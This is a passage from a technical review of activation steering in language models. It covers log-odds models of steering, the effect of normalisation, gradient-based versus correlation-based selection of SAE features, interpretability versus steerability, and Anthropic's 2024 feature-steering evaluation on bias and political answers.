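### Steering as a change of prior

A prompt can move the log-odds too. If it contains enough examples of an assistant answering in character as a psychopath, the model begins to answer that way itself. Bigelow and colleagues put examples and steering into one formula. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, here the persona, and updating it by Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. With $N$ examples in the prompt and a steering coefficient $\alpha$,

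$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + s\,\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds without examples or steering, and $s$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe the evidence, which grows more slowly than $N$ because later examples add less than earlier ones.

The term $s\alpha$ has the same origin as the straight lines above. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a logistic classifier could detect the concept from the activation's position along one direction, and that the directions of other concepts are nearly perpendicular to it. Moving the activation a given distance along that direction then shifts the concept's log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. They describe steering as a change of prior because a prior is the probability a model gives the concept before it processes the prompt.

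Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The table gives the probability of an answer in character:

| Shift from steering ($s\alpha$) | No examples | 16 examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 36 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 50% | 16 |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 4 |

A shift of 2 looks almost harmless with an empty prompt but decides the outcome after 16 examples. Bigelow and colleagues emphasise these sudden transitions, and in particular that a slight change in either control can flip the behaviour. Nothing in the formula jumps. The abruptness is the steep middle of the logistic curve, which the examples have brought within reach. The number of examples at the crossover is

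$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + s\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}$$

They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas. For each persona, the model saw up to 128 examples and then answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the formula's four constants, then predicted the model's average probabilities at steering coefficients left out of the fit. The correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.98 across the personas, and was 0.97 for the crossover points. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B gave overall correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

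This is strong evidence that steering and examples roughly add up in log-odds, but weaker evidence that the relationship is an exactly straight line. Most of the variation in such data is the difference between probabilities near zero and those near one, so any reasonable S-curve in the right place would correlate highly with the data. Bigelow and colleagues also restricted the main analysis to coefficients at which belief changes monotonically.

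Beyond that range the formula fails, and the probability of an answer in character converges to 50%, even with enough examples that it would otherwise be near 100%. The coefficient at which this begins differs between personas and is highest for narcissism, which also responds least to small coefficients. Steering worked in only one or a few layers of each model and had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

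### How normalisation bends the curve

Part of the explanation is a step that the linear model leaves out. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again before the unembedding. For a vector with $n$ entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{n}\;\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot g$$

where $g$ is a learned scale for each entry and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by $\|x\|$ removes the length of the vector, so the next layer receives only its direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues for this reason that experimenters should rotate activations instead of adding to them.

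The geometry is the same as in Xie's rescaling, but here the model itself does the rescaling. As the push grows, the steering component levels off and the part that carries information from the prompt shrinks. If the activation is perpendicular to the steering direction and the push is $k$ times the activation's length, the steering component stays within 4% of a straight line up to a $k$ of about 0.3. A coefficient's position on this curve depends on the activation's length, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength at each token as a fraction of that length, from 0 to 1.

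Suppose nothing else happened between the steered layer and the output. The log-odds would then be

$$\frac{A + Bk}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

where $A$ is the log-odds due to the prompt and $B$ is the amount added by a push of $k = 1$ if there were no normalisation. With a positive $B$ and a prompt that opposes the behaviour ($A < 0$), this expression rises steadily and levels off at $B$. When the prompt favours the behaviour, it peaks at $k = B/A$ and then falls. With $A = 4$ and $B = 2$, for example, the log-odds go from 4 to a peak of 4.5 at $k = 0.5$, and back down to 2.9 at $k = 4$. Strong steering toward something the model was already going to do can thus make it less likely, because it drowns out the prompt's own contribution.

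Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens in the limit for a full transformer steered at every position. The final residual stream is

$$x + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ collects everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ eventually swamps the others, the final normalisation removes its length, and the logits converge to those of the steering vector alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt. In the simple model without normalisation, all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest slope. In a real transformer the logits stop moving, and several tokens can keep a share. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text behaved accordingly in the eleven models, rising in a U-shape around zero and then reaching a plateau.

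The same limit would explain why Bigelow and colleagues found that scores converged to 50%. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of their questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that gives "Yes" the same probability on every question scores exactly 50%, whatever that probability is.

Normalisation can also make steering less effective at a particular layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained to improve reasoning worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces the drop at layer 24 to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector trained to be inserted just after that step recovered most of the lost performance.

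The length of an activation can also matter. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated angle from length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole vector, but did little better than chance from its length alone. However, when activations were turned until the cosine of their angle to the concept direction was 0.7, making them 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept.

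Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. This explanation fits poorly with normalisation, because the next layer receives the same direction whatever the vector's length. A longer vector does reduce the effect of everything that later layers add, since the same addition changes its direction less. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

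### Departure from familiar activations

Normalisation explains a plateau, but the later layers may also simply respond badly to activations unlike any in training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, built a model of the curve on this idea. They assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, a manifold, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. A validity factor $D$ between 0 and 1 expresses the reliability. For positive coefficients,

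$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-r}$$

where $\alpha_+$ is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far it can go before validity drops, and $r$ sets how fast it drops. Negative coefficients have their own three constants.

They measure two quantities for pairs of written answers, one with the concept and one without. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model produces either of the two instead of something else. In their model,

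$$\text{preference} = (s\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c_u\,D_u(\alpha) + b_u$$

where $D_u$ has the same form as $D$, and $c$, $b$, $c_u$ and $b_u$ are constants. Steering affects preference both directly, through $s\alpha$, and through the loss of validity, but it affects utility only through the loss. While $D$ is close to 1, preference follows a straight line of slope $s$.

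With $s = 1$, $L = 50$, $r = 1$ and the other constants at zero, preference is 0.98 at a coefficient of 1, peaks at 3.5 near 7, and falls back to 0.98 at 50. As the coefficient grows, the effect of steering eventually disappears if the exponent $r$ is above one half, levels off if it is exactly one half, and keeps growing, ever more slowly, if it is below one half. With $r = \tfrac12$, $\alpha_+ = 0$ and $L = \|x\|^2$, $D$ becomes $1/\sqrt{1 + k^2}$, which is the shrinkage due to normalisation. Normalisation is therefore a special case of validity decay that does not require a manifold.

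Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. Preference typically grew linearly at first, then bent and flattened. Utility usually peaked near zero, although slight steering sometimes raised it. The theorem on cross-entropy rules out such an increase for a perfectly trained model. The fits explained more than 95% of the variance in most settings.

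That figure is less impressive than it looks because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants. A better test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and predict the results on another. For averaged vectors in Gemma, the predicted preference curve explained 99% of the variance for power-seeking and 75% for the everyday concepts, but for psychopathy it did worse than a flat line at the average. Xu and colleagues never measure an activation's distance from the manifold. They infer the loss of validity from the same curves it is supposed to explain, so the fits describe the curves' shape well but don't show that leaving a manifold causes it.

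Because the curve bends, a single slope that summarises steering depends on the range of coefficients it covers. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses such a slope, taken from the best-fitting straight line through the logit difference. In the example above, the average slope is 0.67 between coefficients of 0 and 5 but 0.11 between 0 and 20. Two slopes can therefore be compared only if they cover comparable ranges.

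### What carries over to SAE features

None of this work tested SAE features. Taimeskhanov and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues used vectors made from averaged activations, and both groups name SAEs as future work. Xu and colleagues also tried trained vectors and changes to the model's weights, with similar curves. Much of the mathematics, however, puts no condition on where the direction came from:

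| Result | What it requires of the direction |
|---|---|
| Logits move in straight lines if the later layers are linear | Nothing |
| Most token probabilities rise and then fall in that case | Nothing |
| A perfectly trained linear model's loss grows with the square of a small coefficient | Nothing |
| Very strong steering makes a transformer's output independent of the prompt | A length above zero |
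| Off-target tokens peak before target tokens | Higher slopes for all target tokens than for all others |
| The probability of the target concept always rises | The same is sufficient |

In the simple model, the difference of means guarantees the condition in the last two rows for averaged vectors. Nothing guarantees it for an SAE feature, because researchers name the feature after the text that activates it, while its decoder direction comes from training on reconstruction. A feature that activates on text about bridges could have its highest slopes on tokens unrelated to bridges.

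*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models activations with and without a concept as two round normal distributions of equal spread, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The log-odds that an activation belongs to the distribution with the concept then change linearly along any direction, and the choice of direction affects only the slope. For a direction $d$ of length one, the slope is $(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot d$. The slope is steepest along the difference of means, and a decoder direction at 60 degrees to that difference would have half the slope.

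The change-of-prior account fits adding to a feature better than clamping it. Adding contributes the same $s\alpha$ for every prompt, while clamping substitutes a fixed amount for any evidence the feature carried from the prompt.

The range over which the effect stays linear can't be inferred from averaged vectors either, because it depends on curvature, and curvature varies greatly between directions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature as how fast the slope of a model's behavioural loss changes with the steering vector. The most sharply curved directions made up only 1 to 5% of an averaged vector's squared length, but steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100% of inputs. Removing them left the vector almost unchanged and typically reduced its curvature by a factor of four. An averaged vector mixes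 many directions, so a few sharply curved ones have limited influence. An SAE feature is a single direction, so its curvature could be much lower or much higher than average.

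## Which features move the output, and how well small changes can be predicted

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates its encoder, but they steer with its decoder direction, so the name may not describe the effect. For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified it strongly after the words "She saw a", the model mostly wrote "school" over and over, as if the last word had been "primary". Later layers use an early feature as information about the text so far, so amplifying it produces whatever tends to follow that text. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 affected the output in a way its activations didn't suggest. None of the tokens that activate it most are words for hair, but amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write about a girl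 in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues call the first kind input features and the second kind output features, and they score every feature for each role. Both scores start from the logit lens, which normalises the decoder direction and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as though there were no later layers. The 20 tokens with the highest values are the ones the feature would promote directly.

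The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. It is 0.82 for the "primary" feature and 0 for the hair feature.

The output score comes from one steered run on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Arad and colleagues raise the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt, then find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, then

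$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The output score is 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

In a test of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model had high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to promote words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

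Features between those two stretches scored low on both counts, even though Templeton and colleagues steered Claude successfully at its middle layer. The low scores are probably due to the logit lens, which ignores the later layers. Those layers can turn a middle-layer feature into words that aren't on the lens's list of 20.

Output scores are useful for deciding which features to steer. Arad and colleagues counted how often the 20 tokens used to compute a feature's output score appeared in steered continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. The test is partly circular because the score and the count are based on the same tokens.

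AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. A judge model rates how well each answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
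| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators published for SAEs. The strictest filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 over their own unfiltered run. The filter discards the features that steer badly, about 60% of them at a threshold of 0.01 in the earlier test, without making any feature steer better, so an experimenter who needs one particular concept may have no feature left.

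### The first-order effect

The output score measures what happens after a very large push. For small pushes, calculus gives an answer without any steering. Let $F(x)$ be the log-probability of the correct answer when the activation at the steered layer is $x$. For a small steering coefficient $\alpha$,

$$F(x + \alpha d_i) \approx F(x) + \alpha\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ contains the rate at which $F$ changes with each entry of $x$. One backward pass through the model computes it, and the same gradient can be reused for every feature in the dictionary, since only the dot product with $d_i$ differs from one feature to the next.

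The last term is the first-order effect of steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call its average over prompts the attribution of the intervention. For an ablation, the edit at each token is $-f_i(x)\,d_i$ instead of $\alpha d_i$, and the attribution sums the effects over all tokens.

The quantity $d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$ is the slope of the response curve at a coefficient of zero. If the curve is straight, this slope predicts the effect of any coefficient; otherwise it is accurate only for small ones.

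### What activation data leave open

Most methods for choosing features look for those whose activations are associated with a behaviour, rather than using gradients. CorrSteer, for example, correlates activations with success on a task. Guo and colleagues proved that such data generally cannot determine even the sign of the first-order effect of changing a feature.

The proof is easiest to follow with two prompts. Suppose their activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the steering direction $v$ is perpendicular to the difference between them. Now imagine a second model whose output is

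$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at both prompts, so the two models produce identical data. But their slopes along $v$ differ by $t$, which can be any positive or negative number. No correlation, significance test or regression on those two prompts can distinguish the models, although steering along $v$ might help in one and harm in the other.

The same argument works for any number of prompts if the edit points at least partly outside the space spanned by the differences between their activations. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the part outside that space typically had over 99.9% of the edit's length. Such a high share is unsurprising, because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences within a group span at most ten dimensions out of 768 to 4,096, so almost any direction would lie mostly outside. With enough varied prompts,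 the differences could span the whole space, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem shows a limit on what small samples of prompts can establish, but not how wrong the usual scores are in practice.

### Three reasons a probe gets the slope wrong

To measure the error, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe to activation data, here a regression of $F$ on the activation's position along $d_i$ at the last token of the prompt. The coefficient is how much higher $F$ is on prompts where that position is one unit further along. Multiplying it by the size of an edit gives the predicted change in $F$. The difference between this prediction and the true first-order effect is exactly the sum of three terms.

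The Stein residual is due to curvature. Suppose, for example, that half the prompts lie on the flat bottom of an S-curve and half on its flat top. A regression line through them is steep, but a small change to the feature barely changes the output for any prompt.

The omitted-variable term comes from other parts of the activation that change along with the feature. If two features always have the same value and the model's later layers use only one of them, a probe on the unused feature attributes the full effect to it, but steering that feature doesn't change the output.

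The edit-gradient covariance is zero when steering by a fixed amount, but it matters for ablations, whose size varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on half the prompts, where the output doesn't respond to it, and 0 on the other half, where the output would rise by 1 per unit of activation. Ablating the feature changes nothing, because it is active only where it has no effect. Multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average sensitivity of 0.5 would instead predict that ablation lowers the output by 0.5.

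Steering changes only one of several related features, so the omitted-variable term may also help explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features to values beyond their natural range.

### Probes and gradients against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast on four models, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose features on about 7,000 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. They fitted the probe within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length, to keep it from merely distinguishing between answers.

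In one test, they took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients for each task, pushed each one in both directions at the last token of the prompt, and computed the change per unit. Each push was a quarter of the standard deviation of the activation's position along the feature's direction, and typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. In another test, they ablated features one at a time, choosing them by FDFI, a statistical measure of a feature's importance for the answer.

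| Model | Probe coefficient divided by steering effect (median) | Ablation sign correct, gradient | Ablation sign correct, probe | Correlation of gradient forecast with ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 130 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 270 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 400 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The gradient predicted the effects of small pushes almost exactly. It had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. This mostly confirms that the pushes were small enough for a linear approximation to hold. The probe's errors are more informative. Its coefficient was over a hundred times too large and had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of the features, depending on the model.

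Selecting features by their probe coefficients inflates the ratio of probe coefficient to first-order effect. For features chosen by FDFI, the probe coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times the first-order effect. Guo and colleagues found in simulations that noise in the coefficients could not produce such a gap by itself. The evidence on signs is weaker, because noise alone would produce many disagreements. Among FDFI-chosen features with both values clearly different from zero, the signs disagreed in 27 of 141 cases.

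The probe scored 17 to 35% on ablations, where guessing would get about 50%, because it reads only the last token. If a feature is active earlier in the prompt but not at the last token, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as an error. In three of the models, this problem affected about 30 to 40% of the combinations of feature and task. Probes that average over all tokens mostly avoid it, but they still overstated the effect and predicted the wrong sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

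In the two Gemma models, the gradient's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the actual effects of ablation, so they were much better at giving the direction of the change than its size. Ablation removes all of a feature's activation, which isn't a small change when the feature is strongly active.

For example, after "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task changes the probability to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd instead raises it to 40.3%, although that edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem for choosing features but isn't separate evidence for it.

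They also compared rules for choosing sets of up to ten features, by ablating each set on prompts not used to choose it. Sets chosen by gradient shifted the answer's log-probability by 1.07 standard deviations on average, and sets chosen by correlation by about 0.12. The gradient rule did better than correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. It also did better than FDFI on average, but the margin could be due to the choice of tasks. These results show that a feature can correlate well with an answer and have very little influence on it. They don't show that CorrSteer picks bad features, since CorrSteer uses correlation with success on the task and adds features instead of ablating them.

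*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best to steer. Features whose directions resemble a linear probe's steered about equally well. This suggests that an SAE can split one usable concept among several features, and that ranking by score would miss some of them.

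### How far the straight line extends

Guo and colleagues then tested larger steering changes, which provided the most direct measurement available of the range in which an SAE feature's effect is proportional to its coefficient.

With pushes of 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations, the gradient still had the right sign for 753, 739 and 712 of 756 FDFI-chosen combinations of feature and task. Under a criterion set beforehand, the gradient's forecast would count as broken if it was off by more than half its size for most combinations in at least three of the four models. None of these pushes met that criterion.

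They also measured pushes in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the test prompts. When the push equaled that maximum, the forecast had the right sign for 95 to 98% of the FDFI-chosen features, depending on the model, and was off by more than half for 4 to 24%. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half for 65 to 74%. The most probable answer token changed in 5 to 22% of cases with the smaller push and in 30 to 68% with the larger one.

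Ranking features is a harder test than predicting the sign of their effects. For each of the 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature had the largest real effect per unit of steering. Guessing would be right in about 3 of the 28.

| Push | Gradient | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 27 | 2 | 4 |
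| 5 standard deviations | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The slope at zero therefore predicts the effect well up to roughly the strongest natural activation, but poorly at five times that level. Golden Gate Claude, at ten times the maximum, was probably far outside the range where the curve is roughly straight. CorrSteer's coefficients are averages of natural activations, so they probably fall within that range at any single token. These comparisons are inexact because Guo and colleagues steered one token of the prompt, Templeton and colleagues steered all tokens, and CorrSteer steers the whole answer.

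Two features of the measurement affect what it says about proportionality, and they work in opposite directions.

The reported effect is half the difference between a positive and a negative push, which hides some curvature. Suppose a push of $\alpha$ changes the output by $\alpha + 0.5\alpha^2$. A push of 1 then gives +1.5 and a push of −1 gives −0.5. Half the difference is 1, which matches the slope at zero, even though the positive push's effect is three times as large as the negative one's. The effect of a push in one direction could therefore stay proportional to the push's size over a shorter range than these results suggest.

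The output is measured as a log-probability rather than as log-odds, which can make the range where linear predictions work look too short. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so it levels off as the answer becomes nearly certain. Suppose an answer starts with log-odds of 2, a probability of 88%, and steering shifts the log-odds by 3 in either direction. The slope at the start predicts a change of 0.36 in log-probability, but half the difference between the two steered log-probabilities is 0.65. The prediction is off by more than half its size even though the log-odds change linearly. This may explain some of the failures at five times the maximum, and repeating the measurement in log-odds would show how many.

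### The same feature in different contexts

An average slope is most useful when the slope is similar for every prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect varies, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method ablates one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records the change in every logit in the vocabulary, giving one vector per context. If the vectors all point in nearly the same direction, the feature has one consistent effect that differs only in strength.

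Hoang and colleagues applied this to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and compared two groups of features. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information. They found these by searching for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word or applying a rule with made-up terms. They found these by looking for features active in at least 90% of a task's examples.

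Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had one consistent effect. Another 2,058, or 19%, had some simpler structure, usually effects that varied within a few dimensions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted no pattern. Of 239 features from the copying, rule and translation tasks, 3 had a consistent effect and 233 had diffuse effects or fitted no pattern.

The pointer-like features also matter. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, ablating nine of them together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The pointer-like features vary in their effects because the correct output depends on the prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so no fixed set of tokens can describe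 what it does.

A feature that fails this test may still be useful for steering, because the test compares changes across the entire vocabulary. A feature could raise "France" relative to "Japan" by the same amount in every context and still fail because thousands of other logits moved differently. An experimenter interested in one outcome could therefore find a consistent slope for it even when the overall effect is diffuse. But given this result, the experimenter can't assume that the slope will be consistent, or that a feature that changes little besides the target on one prompt will do the same on the next.

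Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, developed a way to forecast which features are consistent, using statistics computed before any steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues, in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of decoder directions partly predicts how large a coefficient a feature needs.

### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

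Developers often judge SAEs by how easily people or other models can interpret their features. In the standard automated test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to predict which new texts will activate it. A high score means the description captures when the feature is active. The test never changes the feature, so there is little reason to expect a strong link between its score and how well the feature steers the model.

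Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models, five architectures and six sparsity levels to test whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They scored steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and it had disappeared at 520 active features.

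They then selected features by a measure of their own, the change in token confidence. To compute it, they amplified one feature and recorded how much the log-probability of the model's top token changed, whichever token that was. They ranked the features by the size of this change, tested several subsets and kept the best one for each SAE.

| Features steered | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
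|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 52.5% improvement on the output score, but that number is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Measured against the output score itself, the improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%. The new measure was better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. It works even though it ignores what the feature is supposed to mean. Many features seem to fail at steering simply because they have little effect on the next token.

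After this selection, tau fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that, among the features that steer best, interpretability does not predict how well a feature steers. The true size of the fall is uncertain, because keeping the best of several subsets adds chance variation to the scores, which weakens any correlation.

### Training dictionaries for steering

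The study by Wang and colleagues compares whole dictionaries that differ in architecture and sparsity. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the training loss. They added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_w \left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

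Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contain all the encoder and decoder vectors, and $\lambda_w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss has no sparsity term because this is a TopK SAE, which always keeps a fixed number of features per token, in this case 40. Every decoder vector has a fixed length of one, so in effect the penalty acts only on the encoder.

The penalty was originally meant to make features more stable, because two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points usually learn different features. It raised the share of active features that reappeared across three training runs from under 2% to about 35%.

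Steering also improved with the penalty. The SAEs were trained on Pythia-70M, a small model. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 features from each SAE and used three prompts and a coefficient of 5 to steer every feature that had a valid description. A judge model counted the steering as successful in 6.3% of the texts without the penalty and 13.0% with it. The correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success rose from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak.

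The doubling in success rate depends on which features are counted. All 300 features had valid descriptions without the penalty, but only 185 did with it, and Jedryszek and Crook left out the other 115. If all 115 had failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0%, too close to the 6.3% without it to be clearly different. The penalty may still help someone who wants to steer with features they can describe, because they would have no use for the undescribed ones.

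The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this reduction, which removes redundant and rarely used directions. If so, an ordinary SAE trained with 1,700 features from the start might steer just as well, but they did not train one. They also used a coefficient of 5 for every feature, so the higher success rate could mean either that more features have a useful effect or that more of them have it at that coefficient.

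## Large changes: thresholds, the useful range and collapse

The gradient-based prediction is accurate up to roughly a feature's highest natural activation, but it covers only the probability of a single token. People who steer a model usually want to visibly change whole answers, which requires changing the feature more. Anthropic measured the effects of these larger changes in October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude.

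### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics. Each feature was steered at nine factors between −20 and 20, and the model's knowledge was measured on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features on MMLU and for most on PubMedQA.

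The post refers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for its method, so a factor of 5 presumably means five times the feature's highest recorded activation. This unit adjusts for each feature's natural scale, which may be why one range suited all the features. The edges of that range are approximate, because the nine settings were about five apart across a span of 40. The useful range could be narrower for writing, since a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and can't show the repetition that ruins longer texts.

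Inside the range, the researchers measured bias scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and the share of anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers to opinion questions. The changes below appear to be in percentage points. They are between factors of −5 and 5, except in the last two rows, where they are between 0 and 5.

| Feature | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
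| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 (32% to 50%) |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 |
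| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | −17 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Disability bias | −7 |

The political features mostly shifted answers in the expected direction, but they also had large off-target effects. The pro-life feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigrants taking jobs, although the pro-life feature doesn't seem to activate on text about immigration. The gender feature raised age bias more than gender bias. It activates on discussions of gender bias, yet amplifying it made the model's answers more biased, so a feature's label doesn't determine the direction of its effect. The best results came from the neutrality and multiple-perspectives features, which tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories, though the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy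 on the same test.

These comparisons of endpoints give little evidence about whether the effects are proportional. The full curves are also noisy, because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. For a question with even odds, the standard error is 16 points. Averaged over 100 such questions, it would be 1.6 points for one setting and 2.2 for the difference between two. An effect of 50 points is far larger than this error, but an effect of 3.9 points is less than two standard errors. Anthropic notes that the fluctuations are especially visible around a factor of zero, where precision matters most for testing proportionality.

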